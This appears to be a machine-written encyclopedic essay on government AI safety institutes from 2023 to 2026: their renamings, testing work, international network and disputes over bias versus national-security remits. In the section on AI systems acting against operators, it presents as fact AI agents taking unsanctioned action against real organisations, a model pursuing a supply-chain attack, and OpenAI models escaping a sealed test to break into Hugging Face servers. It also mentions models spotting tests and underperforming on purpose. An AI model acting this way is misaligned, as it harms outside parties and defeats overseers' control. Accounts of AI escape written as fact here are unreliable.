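# The role of AI safety institutes in the late 2020s: company commitments, international standards and national-security testing

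## What AI safety institutes are and how their task changed

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and advise ministers, companies and other governments on the risks. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023. About a dozen countries and the European Union now have such a body or are building one. The names vary and keep changing. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

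The institutes work mainly on *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability at the time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were frontier models when UK AISI tested their hacking skills in the spring of 2026. General-purpose models are hard to judge in advance. A model that repairs one company's software may also find security flaws in another's, and its developer may not know how well it does either until someone tests it.

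This is why there is interest in *pre-deployment testing*, which means testing a model before its developer releases it. The developer gives the institute's staff access to a finished or nearly finished model, and the staff set it tasks in fields where a capable model could do harm, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. They also test the model's *safeguards*, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop it from helping with harmful requests. Wählisch (2026) explains in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that evaluators often reduce a model's safeguards and give it tools and an open internet connection to find the most it can do. When they test the safeguards themselves, they leave them on and try to get past them.

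AI safety institutes test models but are not normally regulators. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares the American centre with the country's road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and then prescribes national standards. An AI safety institute also runs tests and publishes some of the data, but it does not prescribe standards. If UK AISI finds a dangerous capability, Wählisch notes, it cannot necessarily make the company strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or submit the model for more tests. UK AISI has access to the model because the company agreed to provide it.

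### Founding and spread

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park. AISI's progress reports show that it had added 23 researchers and begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024. By May its technical team had more than 30 people, and that month it announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it tests. President Joe Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute, also in November 2023, as NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* recounts. The US institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, which writes guidance and has no power to license AI products.

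In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research and staff. Two joint pre-deployment tests followed, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. Other governments also took up the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of them signed a statement of intent to support such institutes and link them together, and in November 2024 ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

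Germany signed in Seoul, but its National Security Council decided to create an institute only two years later, on 8 June 2026 (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026). By then, the British institute's work had encouraged interest in such institutes abroad. After UK AISI showed in April 2026 that Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

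The table lists the main bodies at the end of 2026. For Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France, India and China, it gives the hosts that the founders named in 2024 and 2025.

| Place | Body and host | Legal basis and resources | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute; Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No power to compel companies; £66 million a year | Tests frontier models and researches serious security risks |
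| United States | CAISI; NIST, in the Department of Commerce | No statute of its own as of June 2026; $10 million a year | Unclassified national-security tests, voluntary standards, contact with industry |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute; Information-technology Promotion Agency | Office within a government agency | Testing methods and guidance |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute; Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Unit of a state research institute; AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Risk research and evaluation |
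| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre; Nanyang Technological University | University centre with a government mandate | Research on testing and safer design |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute; federal innovation ministry | No regulatory powers; C$50 million over five years at its founding | Research on the risks of advanced AI |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute; federal industry department | Still taking shape in May 2026 | Testing, research and information-sharing |
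| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security; prime minister's office and economy ministry | No separate legal entity; draws on four existing organisations | Coordinates evaluation and security research |
| Germany | DE-AISI; federal cybersecurity office and network regulator | Cabinet-level decision of June 2026; legal form open | Scientific advice to the federal government |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute; electronics and IT ministry | Government programme with university partners | Research on safe and trusted AI |
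| European Union | AI Office; European Commission | The EU AI Act, with powers of enforcement | Evaluates and supervises general-purpose models |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | Association of existing research bodies | Research exchange and representation abroad |

Kenya also belongs to the Network. Australia joined before its institute was set up. The institute was "currently being established" when the Australian Government (2026) signed an agreement with Britain in May 2026, eighteen months after the Network began.

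Unlike the other institutes, the European AI Office can enforce the law against the developers whose models it evaluates. Germany's DE-AISI has what Pralle and colleagues describe as a "purely non-regulatory mandate". For now, DE-AISI works as a virtual institute in Berlin, with staff from two agencies that do have enforcement powers. France joined up existing bodies in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation instead of creating a new legal entity.

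The two oldest institutes differ more in funding than in their formal descriptions. The American centre gets about one-eighth as much money as its British counterpart, although it tests the products of a far larger industry. It is also not established by statute. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill to change that, with $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the job would cost.

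### The early remit

The British institute's first stated remit was broad. At the launch, the government said that the institute would examine risks ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to the remote possibility that people lose control of AI completely. "Societal impacts" became one of its early fields of evaluation, alongside misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute had explicitly taken up the potential for AI to manipulate public opinion. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also included a range of harms to people and society among the risks that the government had "previously committed to tackling" through the institute.

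The institute had promised to examine bias, but the work it published in that period was mainly about dangerous capabilities. Its first technical results, in May 2024, covered models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, their skill as autonomous agents, and the strength of their safeguards. Its work on societal effects was smaller in scale. In September 2024 it published a study of whether people want AI to seem more human, and that October it opened a grant scheme that offered researchers up to £200,000 each to work on "systemic" safety, meaning the effects of AI on the institutions and services that come to rely on it.

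In the United States, NIST as a whole had the wide remit, and the institute was the part that dealt with frontier models. NIST had published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before the institute existed. The framework is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It describes the qualities of a trustworthy system, which include the management of harmful bias as well as safety, security and privacy.

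Biden's executive order of October 2023 added tasks with deadlines. It told NIST to write a companion to the framework that would cover generative AI, which produces text and images, and to draw up guidelines for testing models for dangerous capabilities. It also required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The new institute took on much of NIST's share of this work and negotiated with the companies for access to their models. The companion guide came out in 2024 and covers twelve risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, harmful bias and the spread of false information. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The framework survived because it rested on an earlier act of Congress, but the institute lost the presidential instruction that had given it most of its work.

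### Britain, February 2025: from safety to security

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the first of the renamings on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, days after an international AI summit in Paris. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the risks the new name referred to: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announces a criminal misuse team that would work jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties with the defence ministry's laboratory and the national security community. Most of the attention went to its statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

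Accounts differ on whether this was a change of direction. Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security "from the start". eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the move "a significant departure from its original mandate". The launch announcement supports eWeek's view, and the publications of 2024 partly support Hogarth's, because the government had dropped a commitment that the institute had only begun to act on.

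The half of the sentence about freedom of speech is more puzzling, because there is little sign that the institute ever had a programme on it. AISI's list of its posts from February 2024 to October 2026 contains no title on freedom of speech or bias, either before or after the renaming. The blog is an incomplete record of the institute's research, but a programme of any size would probably have appeared there. The closest work is research on how AI influences people, which continued after the renaming. In September 2025 the institute reported on whether chatbots misinform voters. It published a large study of AI persuasion in *Science* that December and was still adding to the series in June 2026.

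Ten days after Munich, the minister put the point differently to Parliament. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) wrote that the team did not focus on free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". The word "deciding" suggests that ministers were assuring the public, and perhaps Washington, that the institute would not rule on what people or machines may say, which it had never had the power to do.

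Other parts of Kyle's department kept the work on bias, including a scheme that funds ways to detect and reduce discrimination by AI systems. The institute's new remit extended beyond criminals and hostile states. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

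### The United States, June 2025: six functions for CAISI

The American change came on 3 June 2025 and went further, since it altered what the body was for as well as which risks it should study. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that national security had long served as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. The centre stayed inside NIST and became industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives it six functions:

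1. To develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards.
2. To make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
3. To assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition.
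4. To look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control or misuse a system.
5. To work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on methods of evaluation and on the evaluations themselves.
6. To represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and to ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards.

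The first two tasks continue much of the old institute's work, in narrower terms. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) also found continuity in the guidance and testing, and a new emphasis on the potential of commercial AI. The third and sixth tasks concern economic rivalry and require a scientific office to take a side. The list doesn't mention bias, but it still covers speech in one form, since a search for malign foreign influence may well involve examining a Chinese model's answers to users.

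President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By October the centre had taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its functions hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the same six items in the same order, with "SI" in place of "AI" and a vaguer reference to NIST staff where the 2025 list named one of the agency's laboratories. Nearly all of the centre's published record dates from before the change, and CAISI remains its more familiar name.

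### The Network, December 2025

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members of the international body also dropped "safety" from its name. They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on how to measure AI systems. It lists the same ten members as at the founding: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. India and China are not members. Members can agree on how to run a test without agreeing on which harms matter most, and after the events of that year they would have struggled to agree on a list of harms. The Network has since focused on best practice in evaluation, the subject of its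 meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

### Three kinds of work and two disputes

Whatever their names, the institutes do three kinds of work, one of which is dealing with companies. Developers have made voluntary public commitments to follow certain safety practices, and the institutes negotiate agreements that let their staff test models. UK AISI signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. No statute requires either company to take part.

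Another task is to help write standards. A *technical standard* is an agreed written specification of how to do, measure or manage something, and it is usually voluntary unless a law refers to it. Most of what the institutes produce is guidance that may later become a standard. In October 2026, for example, the American centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents do things nobody told them to do. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) ranges from technical controls and monitoring to shutdown and notifying the government. The centre has also published draft guidance on measuring uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI model than without it. NIST is taking comments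 on the draft until 22 February 2027.

Most outsiders associate the institutes with testing, which now includes models that no company submitted. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so an institute can test it without permission. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3, and found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 has since involved the security agencies in testing the models most capable in cyber operations.

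Two disputes recur over AI safety institutes, and Germany, which is designing its own institute (DE-AISI) from scratch, is having both in public. One is over what an institute should test. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wants DE-AISI to focus only on the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it also to cover ethics, privacy and human oversight, as well as AI used in policing, healthcare, employment and public services.

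The other dispute is over authority. Wählisch argues that an institute may produce impressive research that changes nothing unless there is a formal way to act on its evaluations, and asks which body could demand a correction when its staff find a serious threat. Pralle and colleagues warn that developers may refuse to show unreleased models to an institute that is too close to a regulator. They suggest that DE-AISI should pass on to the enforcement agencies only general findings that do not identify a developer.

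## The case for concentrating on national-security risks

In 2025 the British and American governments both narrowed the work of their institutes, for reasons that only partly overlap. Kyle told the chair of the Commons science committee that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that the narrower focus matched "public expectations" of such a body. He also wanted economic growth, and the UK government's press release argued that a revitalised institute would raise public confidence in AI and so speed up its use across the economy. Lutnick cared more about freeing industry from regulation. On the evening of his announcement, he described CAISI as a place where people "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to the Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and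 Innovation* (2025).

This section draws the case from both governments' statements and research plans, since neither has set it out as a single argument. Cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction can do severe, irreversible damage. To judge whether a model makes such attacks easier, testers need both secret knowledge and access to unreleased models, and only a state can combine the two. Testers can also compare a model's skill in these fields with that of human experts. There is no comparable standard for political speech, and a state body that grades it invites accusations of censorship and may lose one party's support.

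### Severity

The UK AI Security Institute chooses what to study by asking whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes that risk much worse, and whether a government research body is the right one to reduce it (*Our Research Agenda*, May 2025). Attacks on critical infrastructure and help with biological weapons easily meet all three criteria. Some mistakes are also permanent. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, users can train away its refusals, and no one can recall the copies.

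The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that because American companies lead in AI, the dangers in their models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. On this view, testing an American model also helps estimate early what rivals will be able to do.

The severity of national-security risks is a good reason to study them first, but not to study nothing else. A small staff can prioritize the most severe risks and still spend a tenth of its time on lesser ones. Harms that are minor in each case may also add up when hundreds of millions of people use the same few models. The better argument for a narrow remit is that institutes are better placed than others to test for national-security risks. A university or an equality regulator can check a hiring tool for discrimination, but very few outsiders can safely test how much information a model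 can provide about nerve agents.

Kyle relied on this division of labour when he left bias to other programmes in his department. How well it works depends on what those programmes can do. The scheme he cited first, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, is useful but can't replace a team that can examine a frontier model before its release.

In the United States, it was harder to defend a narrower focus as a division of labour. The White House recommended that NIST delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, but did not move that work to another office. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation in the first place.

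### What only a state knows

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the claim about secret knowledge most directly in a job advertisement. It told applicants that its team would draw on "expertise only available within government", especially from the national security community, to build models of risk "far more developed than those in academia or industry".

For cyber risks, most of that expertise comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. The institute's staff work with the NCSC and the Laboratory for AI Security Research to identify attacks that could do serious harm. They then work out which skills a model would need to carry out or assist each attack, and build tests of those skills. By May 2025 they had more than 80 automated tests. Automated tests often understate what a model can do, so teams of cyber and AI specialists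 also probe models by hand and try to find out how little human help an agent needs to finish a task.

The NCSC also works with the institute on safeguards and defence. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* shows that in September 2025 they published joint work on whether the methods for reporting software flaws would also suit flaws in AI safeguards. In 2026 they wrote together about how defenders can use frontier models, for instance to harden their systems. That October, the two bodies and the Cabinet Office were among those that issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026). UK AISI works with the defence ministry's laboratory on chemistry and biology, and with the Home Office on crime.

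The American equivalent is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The US AI Safety Institute founded it in November 2024, under Biden, and CAISI now chairs it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members were the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The NSA, CISA and ten national laboratories took part through their parent departments. The members develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments in fields ranging from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. That month Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to hand over models with few or no safeguards, and *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that TRAINS would evaluate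 them. The taskforce gives CAISI, which has $10 million a year, access to nuclear and intelligence specialists it could not afford to hire.

In July 2025 the White House's plan gave CAISI more work of this kind. It repeated Lutnick's instructions on testing frontier models and searching adversaries' systems for backdoors, and added that the centre should maintain its tests with the security agencies and recruit leading researchers. The plan gave it a supporting part in several other jobs:

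- collecting intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects
- writing security standards for data centres that serve the military and the intelligence agencies
- advising on a standard of AI assurance for the intelligence agencies
- sharing information on threats to AI systems, and preparing for incidents

This is a lot of intelligence work for an office inside a civilian measurement agency.

The argument from secrecy is strongest for nuclear weapons and parts of biology, where the correct answer to a test question may be secret, and weaker for hacking. CAISI's mandate covers unclassified tests, and when it compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with others, it used nine well-known public benchmarks and one internal test. UK AISI has done some of its research on cyber testing with a private company, Irregular. The argument from access is stronger, because a developer is unlikely to give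 many university laboratories an unreleased model with its safeguards removed.

### What testers can measure

When Lutnick limited CAISI's tests to "demonstrable risks", he was making a point about evidence as well as regulation. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, made a similar point in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* in December 2025, when he praised UK AISI for putting "evidence, not speculation" first. That release compares the results with human skill levels, using tasks for a cyber apprentice, a task that calls for up to ten years' experience, and science questions that PhD-level researchers also answered. UK AISI also planned to measure uplift in studies where people with little skill attempt cyber tasks with either an AI model or only the internet.

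Political bias is harder to measure this way. Before testers can score a model's slant, they have to decide what a neutral answer would be, and reasonable people disagree about that.

But a human baseline measures a model's skill, not the harm it causes. The government acknowledged in the same release that the results were not "an assessment of real-world AI risks today". UK AISI has also shown that researchers can measure social effects. In 2026 it studied how a question's wording makes a model more likely to flatter the user, and whether chatbots say they are machines when asked. It also ran a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity in common office tasks. Difficulty of measurement may be a reason to leave out political bias, but many other everyday effects of AI could be measured.

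### Speech and cross-party support

The argument for keeping institutes out of disputes about speech is partly that it helps them survive changes of government. If an institute rules on which political answers are fair, every new government has a reason to purge it or use it against opponents. American experience gives this some support. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI but kept the institute under another name. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw this as a sign of support from lawmakers in both parties, industry and the public. TRAINS also survived the change of president and grew. But nobody can know whether the institute would have survived if it had run a programme on bias.

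Seven weeks after Lutnick complained about censorship, the same administration gave CAISI a task that involves grading political speech. The White House asked it to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish the results where appropriate. CAISI's staff have to write questions on contested subjects, decide which answers follow the party line, and score the models' responses.

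A defender could reply that propaganda from a hostile state is a security threat, and that testing a Chinese model does not silence any American. That distinction is fair, and the plan gives CAISI no matching test for American models. But the plan also calls for federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", which officials will have to judge. The US government therefore seems to apply its rule against judging speech differently depending on who is speaking. Carvao (2025) noticed a similar tension in Lutnick's announcement, calling its language "somewhat contradictory". The announcement promised both that security standards would not limit innovators and that CAISI would hold their systems to such standards.

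### AI systems that act against their operators

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses the word "security" to cover AI systems that do things nobody asked them to do, as well as threats from enemies such as criminals and hostile states. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, a post it published in March 2025, lists the possibility that developers lose control of highly intelligent systems among the security risks the institute works on. One of its teams studies whether models can get round developers' controls and whether they are inclined to try. The team built a set of 50 tasks to test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet.

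In 2026, during one of the institute's own routine cyber tests, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, and in October it published an analysis of why the model Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software or services that others rely on).

The argument from measurement does not apply well to this part of the remit. UK AISI acknowledges in its agenda that it needs new techniques to detect rare model behaviour, and that a model may recognise a test and deliberately underperform. If the institute studied only what it could measure by comparing a model with an expert, it would have to drop much of this work.

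The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million to fund research on how to make AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control. In *Our priority research areas*, the institute asks applicants to look for ways either to stop AI systems from endangering "our collective security" even when the systems try to, or to design systems that don't try.

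By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round, in which staff shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and 60 won grants. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language that people can inspect. Economists led by Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are working on rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

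The sums are large for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. But the funding may not be regular. In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for that summer, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

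### How far "security" stretches

Loss of control is at least a catastrophic risk, but other parts of UK AISI's agenda are further from what most people mean by national security. Its work on "societal resilience", which began in the year of the renaming, covers overreliance on AI, unstable markets and economic threats from changes in the labour market. Its work on human influence includes the one-sided emotional bonds that people form with chatbots. These may be good subjects for a public institute, but it is hard to see why they belong under security if discrimination does not. In October 2026, Narayan described frontier AI as a question of national security and "also a question of democratic power" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*), which widens the idea of security again.

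The American government has stretched the term "national security" towards economic rivalry, as CAISI's list of functions shows. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, warned against countries that stretch national security to put their own interests first. Xi has his own interests in that rivalry, but Chatham House's objection is more practical: a ban on Chinese models would not stop incidents involving American ones. That month OpenAI's models, running on American chips in an American data centre, reportedly escaped from a sealed test and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face.

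"Security" is therefore too flexible a term to determine what an institute should study. The questions in UK AISI's agenda are a better guide. They cover how severe a risk is, how much advanced AI contributes to it and whether a government body is needed to work on it. However, these criteria would include some work that ministers have ruled out.

### Independence and trust

Critics worry that an institute so close to the intelligence agencies will lose its independence and the public's trust. The ties are close in Britain. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI draws its roughly 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. In September 2026 the government appointed Jade Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer, as its vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's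 AI Taskforce. The institute also admits that it cannot publish all its methods and aims, and its agenda gives no details of its work on dual-use science, research that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

Secrecy makes the results hard to check. The DeepLearning.AI article warned that the US government could hold back or alter a model for reasons that "may not be transparent". A month later, *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026) reported that the National Cyber Director had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

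UK AISI responds that it publishes what it can. It regularly publishes its survey of trends in frontier AI, and one of its teams has the job of being "an independent voice" on the quality of the institute's measurements. It also published the unflattering account of its agents' misbehaviour. Chatham House credits the institute with "world-leading credibility" and thinks Britain's influence over AI depends on this technical reputation.

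This is a reasonable defence of the British institute's record so far. But an internal team cannot replace outside scrutiny, and the institute can publish only as long as ministers let it, as CAISI's experience shows. Its independence from industry also needs watching, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft help fund the Alignment Project while the institute tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

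## The case for a wider remit: bias, speech and everyday harms

The British announcement of February 2025 dismayed organisations that had expected the institute to examine how AI affects ordinary people. LBC reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the government had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias in AI applications. Full Fact, a London fact-checking charity, called the change "disappointing" and, according to UKTN (2025), objected to the move from bias and transparency towards crime and national security.

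Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, raised a different worry in a statement that doesn't mention bias. She welcomed the prospect of more scrutiny for military uses of frontier models, but feared that "under the banner of security" the institute would check them superficially and approve them too early. She also wanted evaluators to avoid industry partnerships. This matters for a wider remit too, since an institute that depends on companies' goodwill for access could be as timid about discrimination as about security.

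### Harms that have already happened

Much of the critics' evidence comes from systems already in use. The Associated Press' *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025) recounts how police in American cities have wrongly arrested Black men because of false face-recognition matches. It also cites research in which self-driving car technology struggled to detect darker-skinned pedestrians, and a test in which popular image generators, asked for a picture of a surgeon, produced a white man about 98% of the time. In 2019, under the first Trump administration, government scientists concluded that face recognition worked unevenly across race, gender and age.

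These examples show that biased AI harms people and that government scientists can measure the bias, but they are weaker evidence about what an AI safety institute should do. Most of the systems are specialised products, and nothing in the institutes' published work suggests that they tested such products under their old remits either. But general-purpose models are starting to be used for the same kinds of decision. Merve Hickok notes in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that American federal agencies already use language models to help deliver benefits and services. Hickok works at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American group that campaigns for safeguards on government AI.

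Some harms also appear only when people use a model. An evaluator can put thousands of questions to a chatbot without learning whether a lonely user will come to depend on it. The methods in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* include randomised trials that measure emotional dependence. For discrimination, a comparable test would send an employer's screening system pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

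That test needs the employer's system, with its instructions and data, as well as the model inside it. This weakens one of the critics' arguments for having the institutes study bias, which is that no other public body has such access to frontier models. Early access puts an institute in a good position to find bias that comes from the model itself before thousands of employers buy it. But it is less useful than access to the employer if the bias depends mostly on how the employer sets up the model. Both kinds of bias surely occur, and only testing could show in what proportion.

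### Whether other regulators can do the job

Kyle had left bias to other parts of his department. A fuller reply to the critics is that equality, consumer and data protection regulators already cover everyday harms. They have legal powers that UK AISI lacks. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks British equality law whether a manager or a computer program made the choice, and those applicants can take the employer to a tribunal.

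These regulators and courts often lack information. A case usually starts with a complaint, but job applicants rarely know why a model ranked them as it did, or even that a model ranked them. If the fault lies in a general-purpose model, a ruling against one employer also leaves that fault in place for every other customer. A regulator could ask the developer for help, but it would need specialists to judge the answer, and UK AISI has spent three years hiring such specialists.

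The government could combine the two. Kyle did not want the institute to decide what counts as discrimination, and it wouldn't need to, because the law already defines it. An equality regulator could specify a test, UK AISI could run it on the models it already has, and the regulator could act on the result.

The institute works in much this way on child sexual abuse images, providing technical knowledge while lawmakers define the offence. Ministers announced in February 2025 that they would make it illegal to own AI tools optimised to produce such images. The UK government then asked the institute's criminal misuse team to explore ways to stop abusers from using the technology. In December 2025 AISI described how it works with government and outside experts to prevent the images from being created and spread. The same arrangement could probably work for discrimination.

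### Fairness leaves the American paperwork

US officials changed the instructions to outside scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute before they changed the institute's name. *Wired* first reported that NIST had issued the new guidance by March 2025. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these partners (Smith, 2025). The earlier agreement had encouraged them to look for bias and discrimination in models' outputs, while the new one told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". The Associated Press later obtained a copy of the new agreement.

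Scientists can tell from a cooperation agreement which work the agency will value, even though the agreement cannot stop anyone from studying discrimination. Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, invented a scale of skin tones that Google uses to make its image tools work better for darker-skinned people. He told the Associated Press that his scale was safe because dozens of products already depend on it, but he answered "Absolutely" when asked whether funding for similar projects could fall.

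NIST has been slower to change its AI Risk Management Framework. The White House told it to delete the framework's references to misinformation and diversity. A year later, in the summer of 2026, a notice above the online text of *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still described the revision as in progress, and the text still included a category on "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". The framework is voluntary, so companies that built their procedures on the old text could keep using it.

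Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser to President Biden, saw an opportunity in the new language. She told the Associated Press that people who call AI systems ideologically biased are recognising the problem of algorithmic bias, which researchers had worried about for years. Google's Gemini shows how closely related the two complaints can be. Google's own research had found that its image generator favoured lighter-skinned people and men when asked to depict various professions. Google overcorrected, and Gemini drew American founding fathers who appeared to be Black, Asian and Native American. A test that compared the generator's pictures with the historical or statistical facts would have caught both errors, but Nelson doubted that the two political camps would work together on such a test.

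### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, the day the White House published its AI plan. The order, which the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) prints in full, covers only the large language models that federal agencies buy. It sets two conditions for them:

- *Truth-seeking*: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
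- *Ideological neutrality*: a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The second condition is less neutral than its title suggests, since the only dogma it names, DEI, is one that the president's opponents tend to favour. The order's definition of DEI includes discrimination by race or sex, which is often illegal anyway, but also "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which academics study. A developer that trained a model to avoid racial stereotypes could reasonably be unsure whether it was complying with the rule.

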